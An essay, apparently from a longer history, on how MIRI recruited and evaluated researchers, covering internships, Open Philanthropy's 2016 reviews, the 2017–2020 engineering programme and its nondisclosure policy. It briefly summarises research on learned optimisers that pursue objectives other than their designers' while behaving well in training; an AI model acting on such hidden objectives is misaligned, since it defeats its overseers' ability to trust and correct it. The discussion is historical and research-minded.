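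MIRI wanted to hire three of the nine interns. By the time it reviewed the year, it had made formal offers to two, and it hoped that at least one would join by the end of 2019. That is a high proportion for an organisation that had once feared that almost nobody on Earth would meet its requirements, though MIRI had already selected these interns and not all of them were there for agent foundations. Four people who attended AIRCS workshops in 2018 went on to internships, and MIRI said that better wages had helped it attract interns, especially those with an engineering focus. It did not name the three it wanted or say what they worked on, so the figures don't show a hiring rate for agent foundations alone.

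Several interns published work in agent foundations. MIRI's list of its notable public research for 2018 includes six posts by Alex Appel and two by Alex Mennen, both summer interns, alongside posts by its own researchers. MIRI called the items on the list "interesting (though not groundbreaking)". One of Appel's posts was about a resource-limited version of reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that lets an agent reason about other agents as powerful as itself without paradox. Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had developed the idea a few years earlier.

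The best-known paper by an intern is "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", whose first author, Evan Hubinger, was a summer intern in 2018. He wrote it with Garrabrant and three people outside MIRI: Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse. The paper is about what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one the designers trained it for, even if the system behaves well in training. This is a form of the subsystem-alignment problem that interns were writing up that summer, so the paper probably grew out of the internship.

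At the start of 2018, Garrabrant had forecast how much progress MIRI would make on each of its four main topics in agent foundations. When he later scored the published work, only subsystem alignment met his forecast, which was for weak-to-modest progress, and MIRI attributed its clearer understanding of that topic largely to Hubinger's paper. The comparison is a little unfair to MIRI's staff, who kept more of their work private than Garrabrant had expected. Even so, a new intern and three outsiders, working with one experienced researcher, had produced some of MIRI's most useful public research of the year. This suggests that a few months of close contact can be enough for the right person, without years of apprenticeship.

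Hubinger then did another internship at OpenAI, where he worked with Christiano, before he became a researcher at MIRI. He chose MIRI because, as he wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he expected it to be the easiest and most convenient place to continue his research in the near future.

### Exercises, a field guide and local groups

Courses and internships took up researchers' time. MIRI also tried to help people who had no access to its staff, and in 2015 it launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website where its researchers and collaborators posted 139 pieces of work in the first year. Readers could follow unfinished research there, which journal papers rarely allow.

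In 2018 Garrabrant published *Fixed Point Exercises*, a set of problems meant to introduce the main ideas and tools of agent foundations. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, if a function halves a number and adds one, its fixed point is 2. Fixed points recur in agent foundations because agents reason about themselves. An agent whose beliefs are partly about those same beliefs needs a set of beliefs that stays the same once the agent has taken them into account. The 2012 result on probabilities and truth relied on a theorem that guarantees a fixed point exists.

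Unlike a paper, an exercise requires the student to prove the theorem herself. In doing so she may notice which approaches fail and why, which is part of what people otherwise learn by watching an expert. The exercises could teach the mathematics that a researcher needs, and perhaps some intuition for it, but because the problems were already chosen, they gave no practice in deciding what to prove.

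*Alignment Research Field Guide*, which the MIRI researcher Abram Demski posted in 2019, addressed that gap more directly. It advised small groups on how to do research together, and MIRI wrote it with its local MIRIx groups in mind. (MIRI had paid for 36 MIRIx events in 2015.) But a group with no experienced member could follow the guide faithfully and still not know whether its ideas were good.

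Nobody seems to have recorded how well the exercises or the MIRIx groups worked. MIRI did not report how many people finished the exercises or how many of its researchers had come through a MIRIx group. Yet these readers and groups were the closest comparison to the fellows and interns, because they had the same written material but much less contact with MIRI.

MIRI also made grants to let technically skilled people retrain. It received $150,000 for this from Open Philanthropy in 2018 and gave two people a total of $54,000 so they could spend three to six months studying with some guidance. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, another nonprofit.

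### Teaching or testing by contact

At the end of 2018 MIRI was trying to hire many programmers and invited them to apply. MIRI (2018) said in its fundraising appeal that it was also hiring for agent foundations, "though at a much slower pace", but it advised those candidates to discuss alignment problems with MIRI and others on the websites Less Wrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or in MIRIx groups. MIRI would then generally hire from people it had got to know in these ways, on visits, or at events like the summer programme.

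MIRI's hiring looks more like a long job interview, in which it waits to see who does good work, than an apprenticeship, in which candidates improve through contact with researchers until they are ready to join. In 2015 Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about how the lengths of proofs might determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Sam Eisenstat showed that the conjecture was false, and then that a revised version was false too. MIRI hired Eisenstat in 2017. According to its *2017 in Review* (2018), the research staff it hired that year also included Demski and Benson-Tilsen, who had both been paid research associates. Of the seven people Bourgon named as associates in 2015, three later joined full time: Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Garrabrant. MIRI could read several pieces of their work before it made an offer.

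Candidates could still have been learning during this time. Eisenstat's refutations were part of an exchange with MIRI's researchers, and both sides may learn from such an exchange what makes a conjecture worth pursuing. An associate who gets comments on her work for a year or two has something like an apprenticeship, even if she lives elsewhere. However, MIRI said in that review that it was still looking for people who were "fairly close on research taste". If it expected recruits to have most of that taste already, it was relying on them to acquire it somewhere else.

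The internships probably taught more than the fellowships because they lasted longer. At eight hours a day, the 18-day course of 2018 took 144 hours, not far above Steinhardt's hundred-hour minimum, and CFAR's classes took up part of that. A ten-week internship at 40 hours a week took 400 hours. MIRI could give that much time to only a handful of people each year and probably chose the more promising candidates, so it is unclear how much of the interns' good results came from the internship and how much from ability they already had.

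In 2018 MIRI had to turn away about 140 applicants, some of whom must have been nearly as promising as the last few it accepted. Comparing how these two groups fared later could have helped show what the fellows' course added, but MIRI's reviews do not mention any attempt to follow up with the rejected applicants.

MIRI's slow hiring, at a few people a year, could also mean either that few candidates were good enough or that MIRI had put most of its recruiting effort elsewhere. Soares said that MIRI had been short of talent from 2013 to 2016, and that if one of its researchers had not joined, the post would most likely have gone unfilled. By 2018 MIRI was aiming to add ten research staff in two years, mainly for its newer programme, with no separate target for agent foundations.

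## Research taste, and whether outside experts could judge the work

MIRI wanted agent-foundations recruits who already shared most of its research taste, and its 2018 update partly explains why. Soares wrote there that the newer, engineering-heavy work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did, which was one reason MIRI could relax its requirements a little for engineering hires. On this account, agent-foundations researchers need taste because they get less of the kind of feedback a programmer gets from running code.

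### Faraday's notebooks and Maxwell's equations

Soares also had a theory of how such judgement spreads. He thought researchers often have mostly correct intuitions long before anyone can state them precisely, and that a field grows quickly only after someone does. His main example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of phenomena using an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a mathematical language for it, and expressed it in three lines. Soares found Archimedes an even more striking example, because Archimedes could do useful work in calculus many centuries before people could teach it to each other.

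MIRI compared the state of its research to Faraday's work on electromagnetism before Maxwell formalized it. Soares called most of MIRI's research at the time "a form of rambling" and saw little point in pressing it on other people until it was clearer. If he was right, a shortage of recruits was to be expected, and it would ease once someone found the equivalent of Maxwell's equations.

The analogy supports apprenticeship less than it first seems to. As Soares told the story, Maxwell learned from reading Faraday, so the intuition could be conveyed in writing, though perhaps only to an exceptional reader. Faraday could also show his experiments to people who did not share his intuition, whereas MIRI had only theorems to show them.

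Soares expected this kind of progress to look unimpressive from outside, because a statement that clears up a confusion usually sounds obvious once somebody has made it. Anna Salamon, the president of CFAR and a MIRI board member, said she would find MIRI's efforts "mostly inane" without the concept of deconfusion. She meant this as a defence of MIRI, but it implies that an intelligent reader without the concept could easily dismiss the work. Soares thought the concept was hard to convey.

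### Skill, ability and outlook

MIRI's claims about who could do this research have very different consequences for recruiting. The story about Faraday suggests a skill that people cannot yet put into words but might pass on to others. The "atypical breed of mathematician" suggests that few people have the ability at all. Soares wrote that many of MIRI's staff "came in with" a taste for getting the foundations of things right, often from a background in fundamental physics, which sounds like something MIRI selected for rather than taught. When he wrote that people can take months or years to adopt MIRI's worldview, he was describing agreement, which a person can reach without becoming any better at research. He acknowledged that people might also come to agree because they had been "tricked by false-but-compelling ideas".

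In 2022 Yudkowsky emphasised ability. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, from that year, is his list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, will kill everyone. He settled for a badly organised version after several failed attempts at a well-organised one. One commenter took his main complaint to be that nobody else was discovering new items for the list. The commenter distinguished people who could write such a list from scratch from those who contributed only when prompted. The commenter suggested that even Hubinger's paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, might fall short of this standard, and imagined that Yudkowsky saw it as a publishable version of an idea he already had and learned nothing new from it.

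An apprentice could hardly meet this standard, because anyone Yudkowsky had taught to see the problems would have had prompting. If this is what the research requires, MIRI could only search for such people and hope to recognise them. MIRI's later view that humans should first enhance their own intelligence supports the same conclusion. But the commenter also doubted that Yudkowsky had worked everything out "from the empty string", because Yudkowsky's own essays about how his thinking had developed did not quite fit that account. He had started out wanting to build such an AI as fast as possible, so he evidently learned to see the dangers later, though perhaps without a teacher.

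That year Yudkowsky also tested the public. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he challenged readers to write a better list than his of principles for corrigible AI systems, which let people correct them or switch them off. He was writing his list as part of an online novel, expected to spend about an afternoon on it, and planned to publish it in a day or so. *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled*, which took about three hours to write, expands one of the replies and describes many of the others as great. Another respondent had no interest in listing properties because he thought corrigibility was more likely to be one crisp property. With a deadline of about a day, the test could only measure what people could already do. To find out whether they could learn to do it, Yudkowsky would have had to set a similar task before and after they had worked with MIRI for some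 months, and have someone else mark the answers.

Outsiders' opinions of MIRI's papers offer another way to separate these claims:

- If contact teaches taste, people who spend more time with MIRI's researchers should come to value the work more, and should get better at telling which lines of research will lead somewhere.
- If the ability is rare, a few strangers should see the value almost at once, and most people should never see it however long they spend.
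- If outlook is what matters, people's ratings should follow their beliefs about how hard it is to make AI safe, even where they agree about the mathematics.

### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy sought outside experts' opinions of MIRI's research in 2016, while deciding whether to fund MIRI. It asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. All belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations concerned with how an ideal system should reason and make decisions. The selection favoured newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether an additional researcher would produce anything valuable.

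Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine-learning researcher at Google. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was confidential and not yet written up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it might make AI safer, and talked to MIRI's staff many times. The advisers and grant staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

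Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei already knew MIRI from its early workshops and the October 2013 conversation, while the professors read the papers with much less background.

Before the reviews came in, Soares estimated how the outside reviewers would rate the four written papers. He published the estimates afterwards, with a warning that he had not thought very hard about them. The table lists them beside the reviewers' actual ratings.

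| Result | Subject | Soares's forecast (bad / middling / good) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software that checks proofs about software that checks proofs | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Estimating the answers to problems that are too costly to solve exactly | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities for mathematical statements that respect the logical relations between them | 20% / 60% / 20% | Sound but unexciting |
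| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Predicting computations whose results arrive later and later | 35% / 57% / 8% | Simple, with gaps in the proofs |
| Logical induction | Respecting logical relations and learning from patterns at once | No forecast | No outside review |

The reviews of the three finished papers are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside reviewer of the first paper found it exceptionally well written and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One adviser thought it the most impressive work by MIRI that he or she knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, using logic where it helped, and so thought that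 difficulties specific to proving theorems would probably not affect them. The other adviser also recognised the skill in the work and doubted its usefulness, but found the paper about as promising as other proposals in AI safety, and thought that anyone who considered the matter clear-cut had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument.

The paper on delays did worst. One reviewer thought any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another guessed that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write up a correct proof, which MIRI's researchers had not produced. The same reviewer thought it was nearly self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises only because computing power is limited.

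A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" complained that its algorithm was extremely slow and probably gave no way to tell how far an early estimate was from the final one. The reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted reading their other papers carelessly. An adviser wrote that the result did not feel "to my aesthetic" like a deep one, but thought it very possible that they had misunderstood it. These comments suggest that the critics and MIRI had different tastes, but don't show whose was better.

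Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda, and tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do substantially better. This comparison is surprising if MIRI's senior researchers were passing on a valuable skill to newer colleagues. Perhaps they supervised too little, or taught something the advisers did not value.

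These doubts directly affected hiring. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, mainly because of its reservations about the research. It gave that much because it was unsure of its own judgement, valued MIRI's early work on AI risk, and thought the grant would bring more technical people into a neglected field. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Even so, MIRI (2016) expected to double its research team again with this money and other donations.

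### MIRI's reply

Soares described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable, but he thought the reviewers had missed how two of the papers fitted together. "Inductive Coherence" deals with logical relations, such as the rule that if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most one. The paper on delays deals with patterns, such as those in the digits of π. The simple methods for handling the two turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction. MIRI was therefore more confident than the reviewers that these papers were steps in the right direction. Soares wrote that if the reviewers could not see this, perhaps MIRI had explained the papers badly, or their importance was hard for anyone to judge from the papers alone.

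This is the best evidence that MIRI's researchers had a taste the reviewers lacked, because two papers that looked minor led to MIRI's most admired result. But MIRI already had that result when it sent the papers, so it was not making a risky prediction. The adviser who invoked aesthetics also thought, after reading one of MIRI's blog posts, that the difficulty of reconciling the two ideas might be more interesting than the paper itself. The adviser was still not very optimistic, but could imagine it leading to something more exciting. A short written explanation had conveyed a good part of what mattered, which suggests that some of this knowledge was missing from the papers.

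Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, wrote that MIRI's approach was to look for places where the best theories of reasoning break down and to "tug" on those loose threads. He said that choosing a thread was a matter of mathematical intuition, and that explaining the reasoning behind such intuitions "turns out to be really difficult". He hoped people could judge these intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving such problems or failing to.

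Yet Soares attributed most of the difference in priorities between MIRI and the advisers to two other disagreements rather than to tacit skill. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be harder to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more feasible for basic research to change what kind of AI people build first. Someone can dispute these beliefs about AI and its future without lacking mathematical taste.

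Soares correctly predicted the general tone of the reviews. He expected reviewers to complain that the paper on delays ignored standard simplifications, and they did. One such complaint was mistaken, since the reviewer asked why MIRI had not used a well-known forecasting method, but the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. However, Soares gave the paper that outsiders liked best only a 10 per cent chance of a good rating, and he expected nobody to question the correctness of the paper on delays. When a reviewer did, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications. MIRI could predict outsiders' reactions fairly well, but that doesn't show that their criticisms were wrong.

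Yudkowsky had argued before the review that the techniques that end up in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He regarded difficult-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still flailing. This is a fair warning against judging research by its difficulty, but it gives reviewers little basis for a technical judgment, since a result they find easy may be a simple core and one they find hard may be flailing. Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect, Yudkowsky's own example of a simple core, won wide recognition, so simplicity alone does not explain why MIRI's papers failed to impress reviewers.

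### Dewey's assessment and the second grant

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who by then ran Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own view of highly reliable agent design. He wrote that he had often left conversations with MIRI without a crisp statement of why it thought this research was so important, so he put the case in his own words. In his version, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should start by gaining that understanding. Soares called this a decent summary, with some corrections. For instance, he expected that a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working.

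Dewey agreed with much of the argument but doubted its conclusion. He thought that if the research matured while people did little other work on alignment, it had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping to make the first advanced systems safe. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Soares answered that basic theory had often been useful, citing the influence of Bayesian probability on machine learning.

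Dewey lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent once he allowed for other approaches. The one he found most promising was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought a system would be unlikely to reach a very harmful decision if people approved of each step of its reasoning.

Dewey also asked whether MIRI's isolation from universities and its unusual way of writing could explain why so few AI researchers supported the work. He thought they explained some of it, but most reviewers had described the papers accurately, and AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, including corrigibility. In decision theory, he was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance, because a few philosophers who had seriously examined the work thought so. Yet it had won few advocates in the profession, so experts could evidently overlook good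 work by MIRI. He did not draw the same conclusion about highly reliable agent design, because he knew of no comparable endorsement from AI researchers.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had previously found nobody of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It then gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it was more confident that the research had at least a small chance of being extremely valuable.

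One stranger's enthusiasm is consistent with the idea that a few people can see the value of this work without an apprenticeship. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that logical induction was a better result than those the professors had read. Either way, admiring the result doesn't mean thinking it will make AI safer, which is what the advisers mainly doubted.

The people with the most exposure to MIRI are more informative. After about 100 hours of study, Dewey could state MIRI's argument well enough to satisfy Soares, though he still misunderstood how far MIRI chose its problems with particular kinds of failure in mind. Someone who believes that judging the work takes a tacit skill could object that Dewey had only read and talked about the research, never tried to do it. That objection does not apply to Christiano, who had proved theorems with MIRI's researchers. He had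 thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, as one would expect if experience helps people appreciate it. But Dewey's preferred alternative, training AI systems on human reasoning, came largely from Christiano's writing. Working closely with MIRI may have raised Christiano's opinion of agent foundations, but it did not persuade him to make it his own research focus.

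## The drive to hire engineers, 2017 to 2020

For its theoretical work, MIRI wanted recruits who already shared most of its research taste. For the programme it began in 2017, it relaxed that requirement and looked for strong programmers, including people who had never done research. If a shortage of people with the right taste had been limiting its hiring, the change should have helped. The episode is only a rough natural experiment, because MIRI also changed its spending, recruiting methods and publication policy in the same few years.

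### Why the new programme could use programmers

The 2017 research directions developed from separate ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI kept the technical details private, but its 2018 update described three broad aims. The first was to find a new foundation for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for good solutions. Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers to reduce the system's errors, and it is very hard to tell what the finished system has learned. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but easier to understand and align, even if it ran more slowly. The second aim was to work out how parts of thinking could be made transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. The third was to run computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had tried before.

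Much of this meant building software to test the researchers' intuitions. MIRI wrote a lot of it in Haskell, a programming language with a strict system of types. A type specifies what kind of data a piece of a program takes in and gives back. Before the program runs, a type checker confirms that the pieces fit together, and it rejects the program if, say, one piece needs a number and another supplies a word. Some related languages have dependent types, which can also express mathematical claims. For example, a sorting function's type can require the output to contain the same items as the input, arranged in sorted order. If the function passes the checker, that proves it sorts correctly.

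MIRI thought it could absorb engineers because the work it advertised had clear feedback, such as "did my code type-check?" or "do we have a proof?" A programmer with a well-defined task could check for herself whether she had finished, and would presumably need less correction from senior researchers than a mathematician choosing her own theorems. MIRI wanted people with the ability of a high-end Google programmer, but did not require a PhD, a background in machine learning or research experience.

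However, a type checker cannot check whether a program was worth writing, so somebody still had to decide which intuition to test and what the result meant for alignment. MIRI said it could relax its requirements on taste only "somewhat", and warned that people who were not excited by logical induction or its decision theory would probably not be excited by the new work either. The experiment therefore compares very strict requirements on taste with moderately strict ones.

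### Eight additions in two years

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten new research staff within two years. The table draws on MIRI (2018), MIRI's later review of that year, and MIRI (2019).

| Date | Research staff added | MIRI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 2 | Ten by the end of 2019 still "doable (though ambitious)" |
| May 2019 | 3 | Six to eight most likely, nine or ten possible |
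| December 2019 | 8, with a ninth due in February 2020 | About ten more by the end of 2021 |

The three additions by May 2019 were Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced five more, and a sixth who would start in February. MIRI was then two short of its target. It counted 20 people on its research team, including the February recruit and one person on a six-month trial.

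Only some of these people were programmers who MIRI hoped would come to contribute to its research. Kmett was already well known for his Haskell libraries, and MIRI hired him partly so that he could keep improving programming languages, though he also helped with its engineering projects and recruiting. Hubinger, the former intern, joined to continue his own public research. Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, fits the description better. Rafe Kennedy had worked at a data science startup and then as an independent researcher on existential risk. Seraphina Nix, who was recruited in February, was finishing a degree in mathematics.

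MIRI hired six researchers between the start of 2014 and October 2016, or about two a year. In 2018 and 2019 it added about four a year. This increase would be expected if its demand for taste had limited earlier hiring, but MIRI's spending also rose, from $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $3.75 million in 2018 and about $6 million in 2019. An organisation that nearly triples its budget can usually hire more people, even if its requirements don't change.

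### Workshops, wages and retraining

MIRI found most of its recruits in this period through AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops it ran with CFAR. It held the first in February 2018 and seven more that year. Each lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all expenses. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also did much of its recruiting, admitted only people he thought were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. Participants discussed the dangers of AI, practised some of CFAR's reasoning techniques, and heard about the work of MIRI and other safety groups.

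Of the people who attended the workshops in 2018, one joined MIRI full time, four became interns, and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to different safety organisations. Arthur Milchior wrote in *AIRCS Workshop* (2020) that about 20 people attended the workshop he went to. If the 2018 workshops were the same size, roughly 160 people attended them, of whom one had joined full time by the end of the year. The workshops probably led to more hires later, since MIRI wrote in 2019 that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS. MIRI ran eight more workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020.

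The workshops and internships accounted for much of MIRI's extra spending on recruiting in 2018. MIRI also spent an unplanned $300,000 or so on securing and fitting out a new office, and it raised the pay of existing staff, some of whom had been earning well below market rates. Money does not seem to have become scarce afterwards, since in 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, partly for workshops and internships.

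In 2018, Open Philanthropy funded retraining grants under the name AI Safety Retraining Program. The grants could remove a financial obstacle to changing careers, but they did not provide an apprenticeship in MIRI's own research. Wainwright, the only recipient MIRI named, went to work elsewhere.

### Why MIRI hired fewer engineers than it expected

In November 2018 Shlegeris predicted that MIRI would probably hire about ten engineers over the next year. A year later he put the actual number at about five, speaking for himself rather than for MIRI in the public Q&A *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019).

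Shlegeris had come to think that MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability than he first believed. The work involved such abstract computer science that small differences in competence seemed to make large differences in output. MIRI's code also relied on abstractions that helped programmers who understood them well but hindered those who did not. MIRI did not require Haskell and had hired people who knew none. Shlegeris had also decided that it was worth getting to know candidates through internships or trials before offering them permanent jobs, which delayed some hires.

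Another reason he gave was MIRI's fairly flat management structure, which required engineers to make many of their own decisions about what to work on and how. To do this well, they needed to understand the whole project and how their own part fitted into it. The programme was supposed to need less taste from each recruit, but the engineers' jobs still required a good deal of it.

Shlegeris thought it plausible that, with more management capacity, MIRI could have hired engineers who were excellent in many ways but lacked some of the qualities it was looking for. If so, the shortage resulted partly from how MIRI organised the work. An experienced researcher could have set tasks for several programmers, though this would have left less time for the researcher's own work. Shlegeris was well placed to notice this because he both interviewed engineers and worked on the research, but MIRI does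 not seem to have tested the idea.

Competition from other employers makes the figures harder to interpret. Better wages had helped MIRI attract engineering interns, but pay was not always decisive. Shlegeris described one talented person who stayed in a comfortable, well-paid job because moving seemed too inconvenient, though the alternative would also have paid well. Another thought advanced AI was probably a long way off and chose work that seemed more fun and used their existing skills better. MIRI also required people to be in Berkeley for the projects it found most exciting. When it widened its search from mathematicians to programmers, it gained many more possible candidates, but many more employers were competing for them. The demand for taste may therefore have held hiring back more than the modest rise in numbers suggests.

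### A programmer MIRI turned down

Milchior, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory (the study of simple abstract machines), applied to MIRI in 2019, after Shlegeris publicly urged software engineers who could imagine working there to apply. He took an online quiz and had two interviews of an hour each. In the first, he said he was not convinced that MIRI's work was important, and that MIRI had an incentive to be persuasive because it depended on donations. He expected this to end his application, but the interviewer seemed untroubled.

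MIRI then paid Milchior to spend two days on a programming problem and invited him to an AIRCS workshop. A few days after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go any further for the time being. Milchior had hoped for an internship. He suspected he had failed because he doubted the risk from AI was as high as the staff believed, said so openly, and found most of the talks too general to say anything concrete about. One staff member had told him his questions meant he did not really understand the risks.

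In a reply to the account, Shlegeris called Milchior "a really smart, good programmer" and confirmed that he had done well on the programming problem. Milchior's limited background in AI safety was the difficulty. Shlegeris had guessed before the workshop that this would make Milchior a poor fit for the moment, but invited him in case that guess was wrong. So MIRI rejected someone with the programming ability it wanted. It could have hired him and let him learn about AI safety on the job, as Milchior had thought it might. The rejection fits the explanation that MIRI required agreement with its worldview, but it also fits a reluctance to spend time on onboarding.

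Secrecy probably made it harder for MIRI to judge whether candidates would be good at the work, and for candidates to decide whether they believed in it. Milchior went to the workshop to learn what a person could do to make AI safer, and he left still not knowing what MIRI would have wanted a developer to do. A staff member suggested that he read online discussions of alignment and write down any ideas he had. By then MIRI was withholding the details of its engineering work, partly for fear of helping other people build dangerous AI.

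The workshop was also an awkward setting for a job interview. Staff asked participants to practise CFAR's techniques on real problems, and one of Milchior's biggest problems was that he needed a job, which he could not discuss freely with people who might influence whether he got one. Shlegeris agreed that this was awkward and wished he knew how to do it better. Anna Salamon, who helped run the workshops, added that AIRCS was only partly for recruiting, and that some people came back several times over months or years as they got to know the field. Milchior's is only one case, and he acknowledged that the rejection had probably affected how he wrote about it. Shlegeris also thought Milchior had misinterpreted some of what the staff said.

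### The December 2020 verdict

MIRI grew less satisfied with its new programme. It called progress in 2018 steady and significant, but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. At the end of 2019 Soares reported that the year's progress had also been slower than expected. He and his colleagues would spend hours on an obstacle before realising they had been thinking about it wrongly. They might notice, for instance, that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and similar relations, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Soares valued these discoveries, but was disappointed by how long it had taken to clear up his own confusions. Extra programmers probably could not have sped up that part of the work much.

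In March 2020, MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas because of the pandemic, and many of its researchers lived and worked together there in small groups. According to MIRI (2020), this brought surprisingly large benefits, including faster feedback and more frequent changes of direction. The biggest change was that MIRI gave up the 2017 research directions as its main focus. Soares wrote that December that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep giving it most of their effort. They felt it was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

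Soares was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's poor execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the underlying theory. If MIRI executed the project badly, better management or more good engineers might have saved it. If the domain was too hard, hiring ten people rather than eight would have made no difference. A flaw in the theory would be the most awkward explanation for MIRI's emphasis on taste, because the people whose taste set the standard for recruits would have chosen the wrong project. In 2018 Soares had written that the work kept opening up promising lines of inquiry and that "none of us expect this research to die soon", but the programme's leaders lost confidence in it about two years later. He had also called it "blue sky" research, so one failure does not show that their taste was bad, but it is a reason to be cautious about judging recruits' ability by how closely they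 shared that taste.

Lack of money is an unlikely cause. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and had received enough support that it held no formal fundraiser that winter. The engineers' contribution is much harder to assess because MIRI kept the results private. Outsiders cannot tell how soon new recruits became useful, or whether better ones would have changed the outcome. The hiring figures are evidence about how well MIRI could find and judge programmers, but they provide almost no evidence about onboarding.

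After the decision, some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that particularly suited them, some tried to rescue the 2017 research, and others turned to new experiments. In *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, a MIRI board member told a frustrated applicant that MIRI was hiring less because the pandemic ruled out the in-person internships it had often used to get people started. Some of its research programmes were also reconsidering their direction before hiring more people.

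MIRI had continued agent foundations on a smaller scale alongside the engineering work, and Soares's verdict did not cover it. MIRI's favourites among its public research of 2020 were two new frameworks in this area. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption of a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and treat the boundary as depending on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism is about how an agent should reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses it can consider, as can easily happen when the agent is smaller than the world it lives in. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, developed it with Alex Appel, who had been a summer intern in 2018.

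## The 2018 decision to keep research private

In the November 2018 update inviting engineers to apply, MIRI also announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of what its researchers found would now "remain internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decided to release it, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI had occasionally held results back before, but it had also published papers and run a public forum for unfinished work.

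The policy covered agent foundations as well as the programme begun in 2017. Soares wrote that he was trying to explain how he thought about the decision, and did not claim that his reasons would persuade any rational person in his position.

### MIRI's reasons

MIRI kept its research private partly to save time. Soares thought advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe and did not know how much time was left, so he wanted researchers to look for new insights instead of explaining old ones or defending their intuitions to a wide audience. MIRI also no longer saw outreach as its job, because most people working on AI safety already seemed to be trying to influence the field, and MIRI thought it was better placed to work directly on the core problems.

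Soares also thought outsiders would lose little, because engineers had no use for logical induction and most of MIRI's newer ideas were still half confused. This is reasonable for engineers, but an aspiring researcher may learn more from watching a colleague repair or abandon a half-formed idea than from reading a finished proof.

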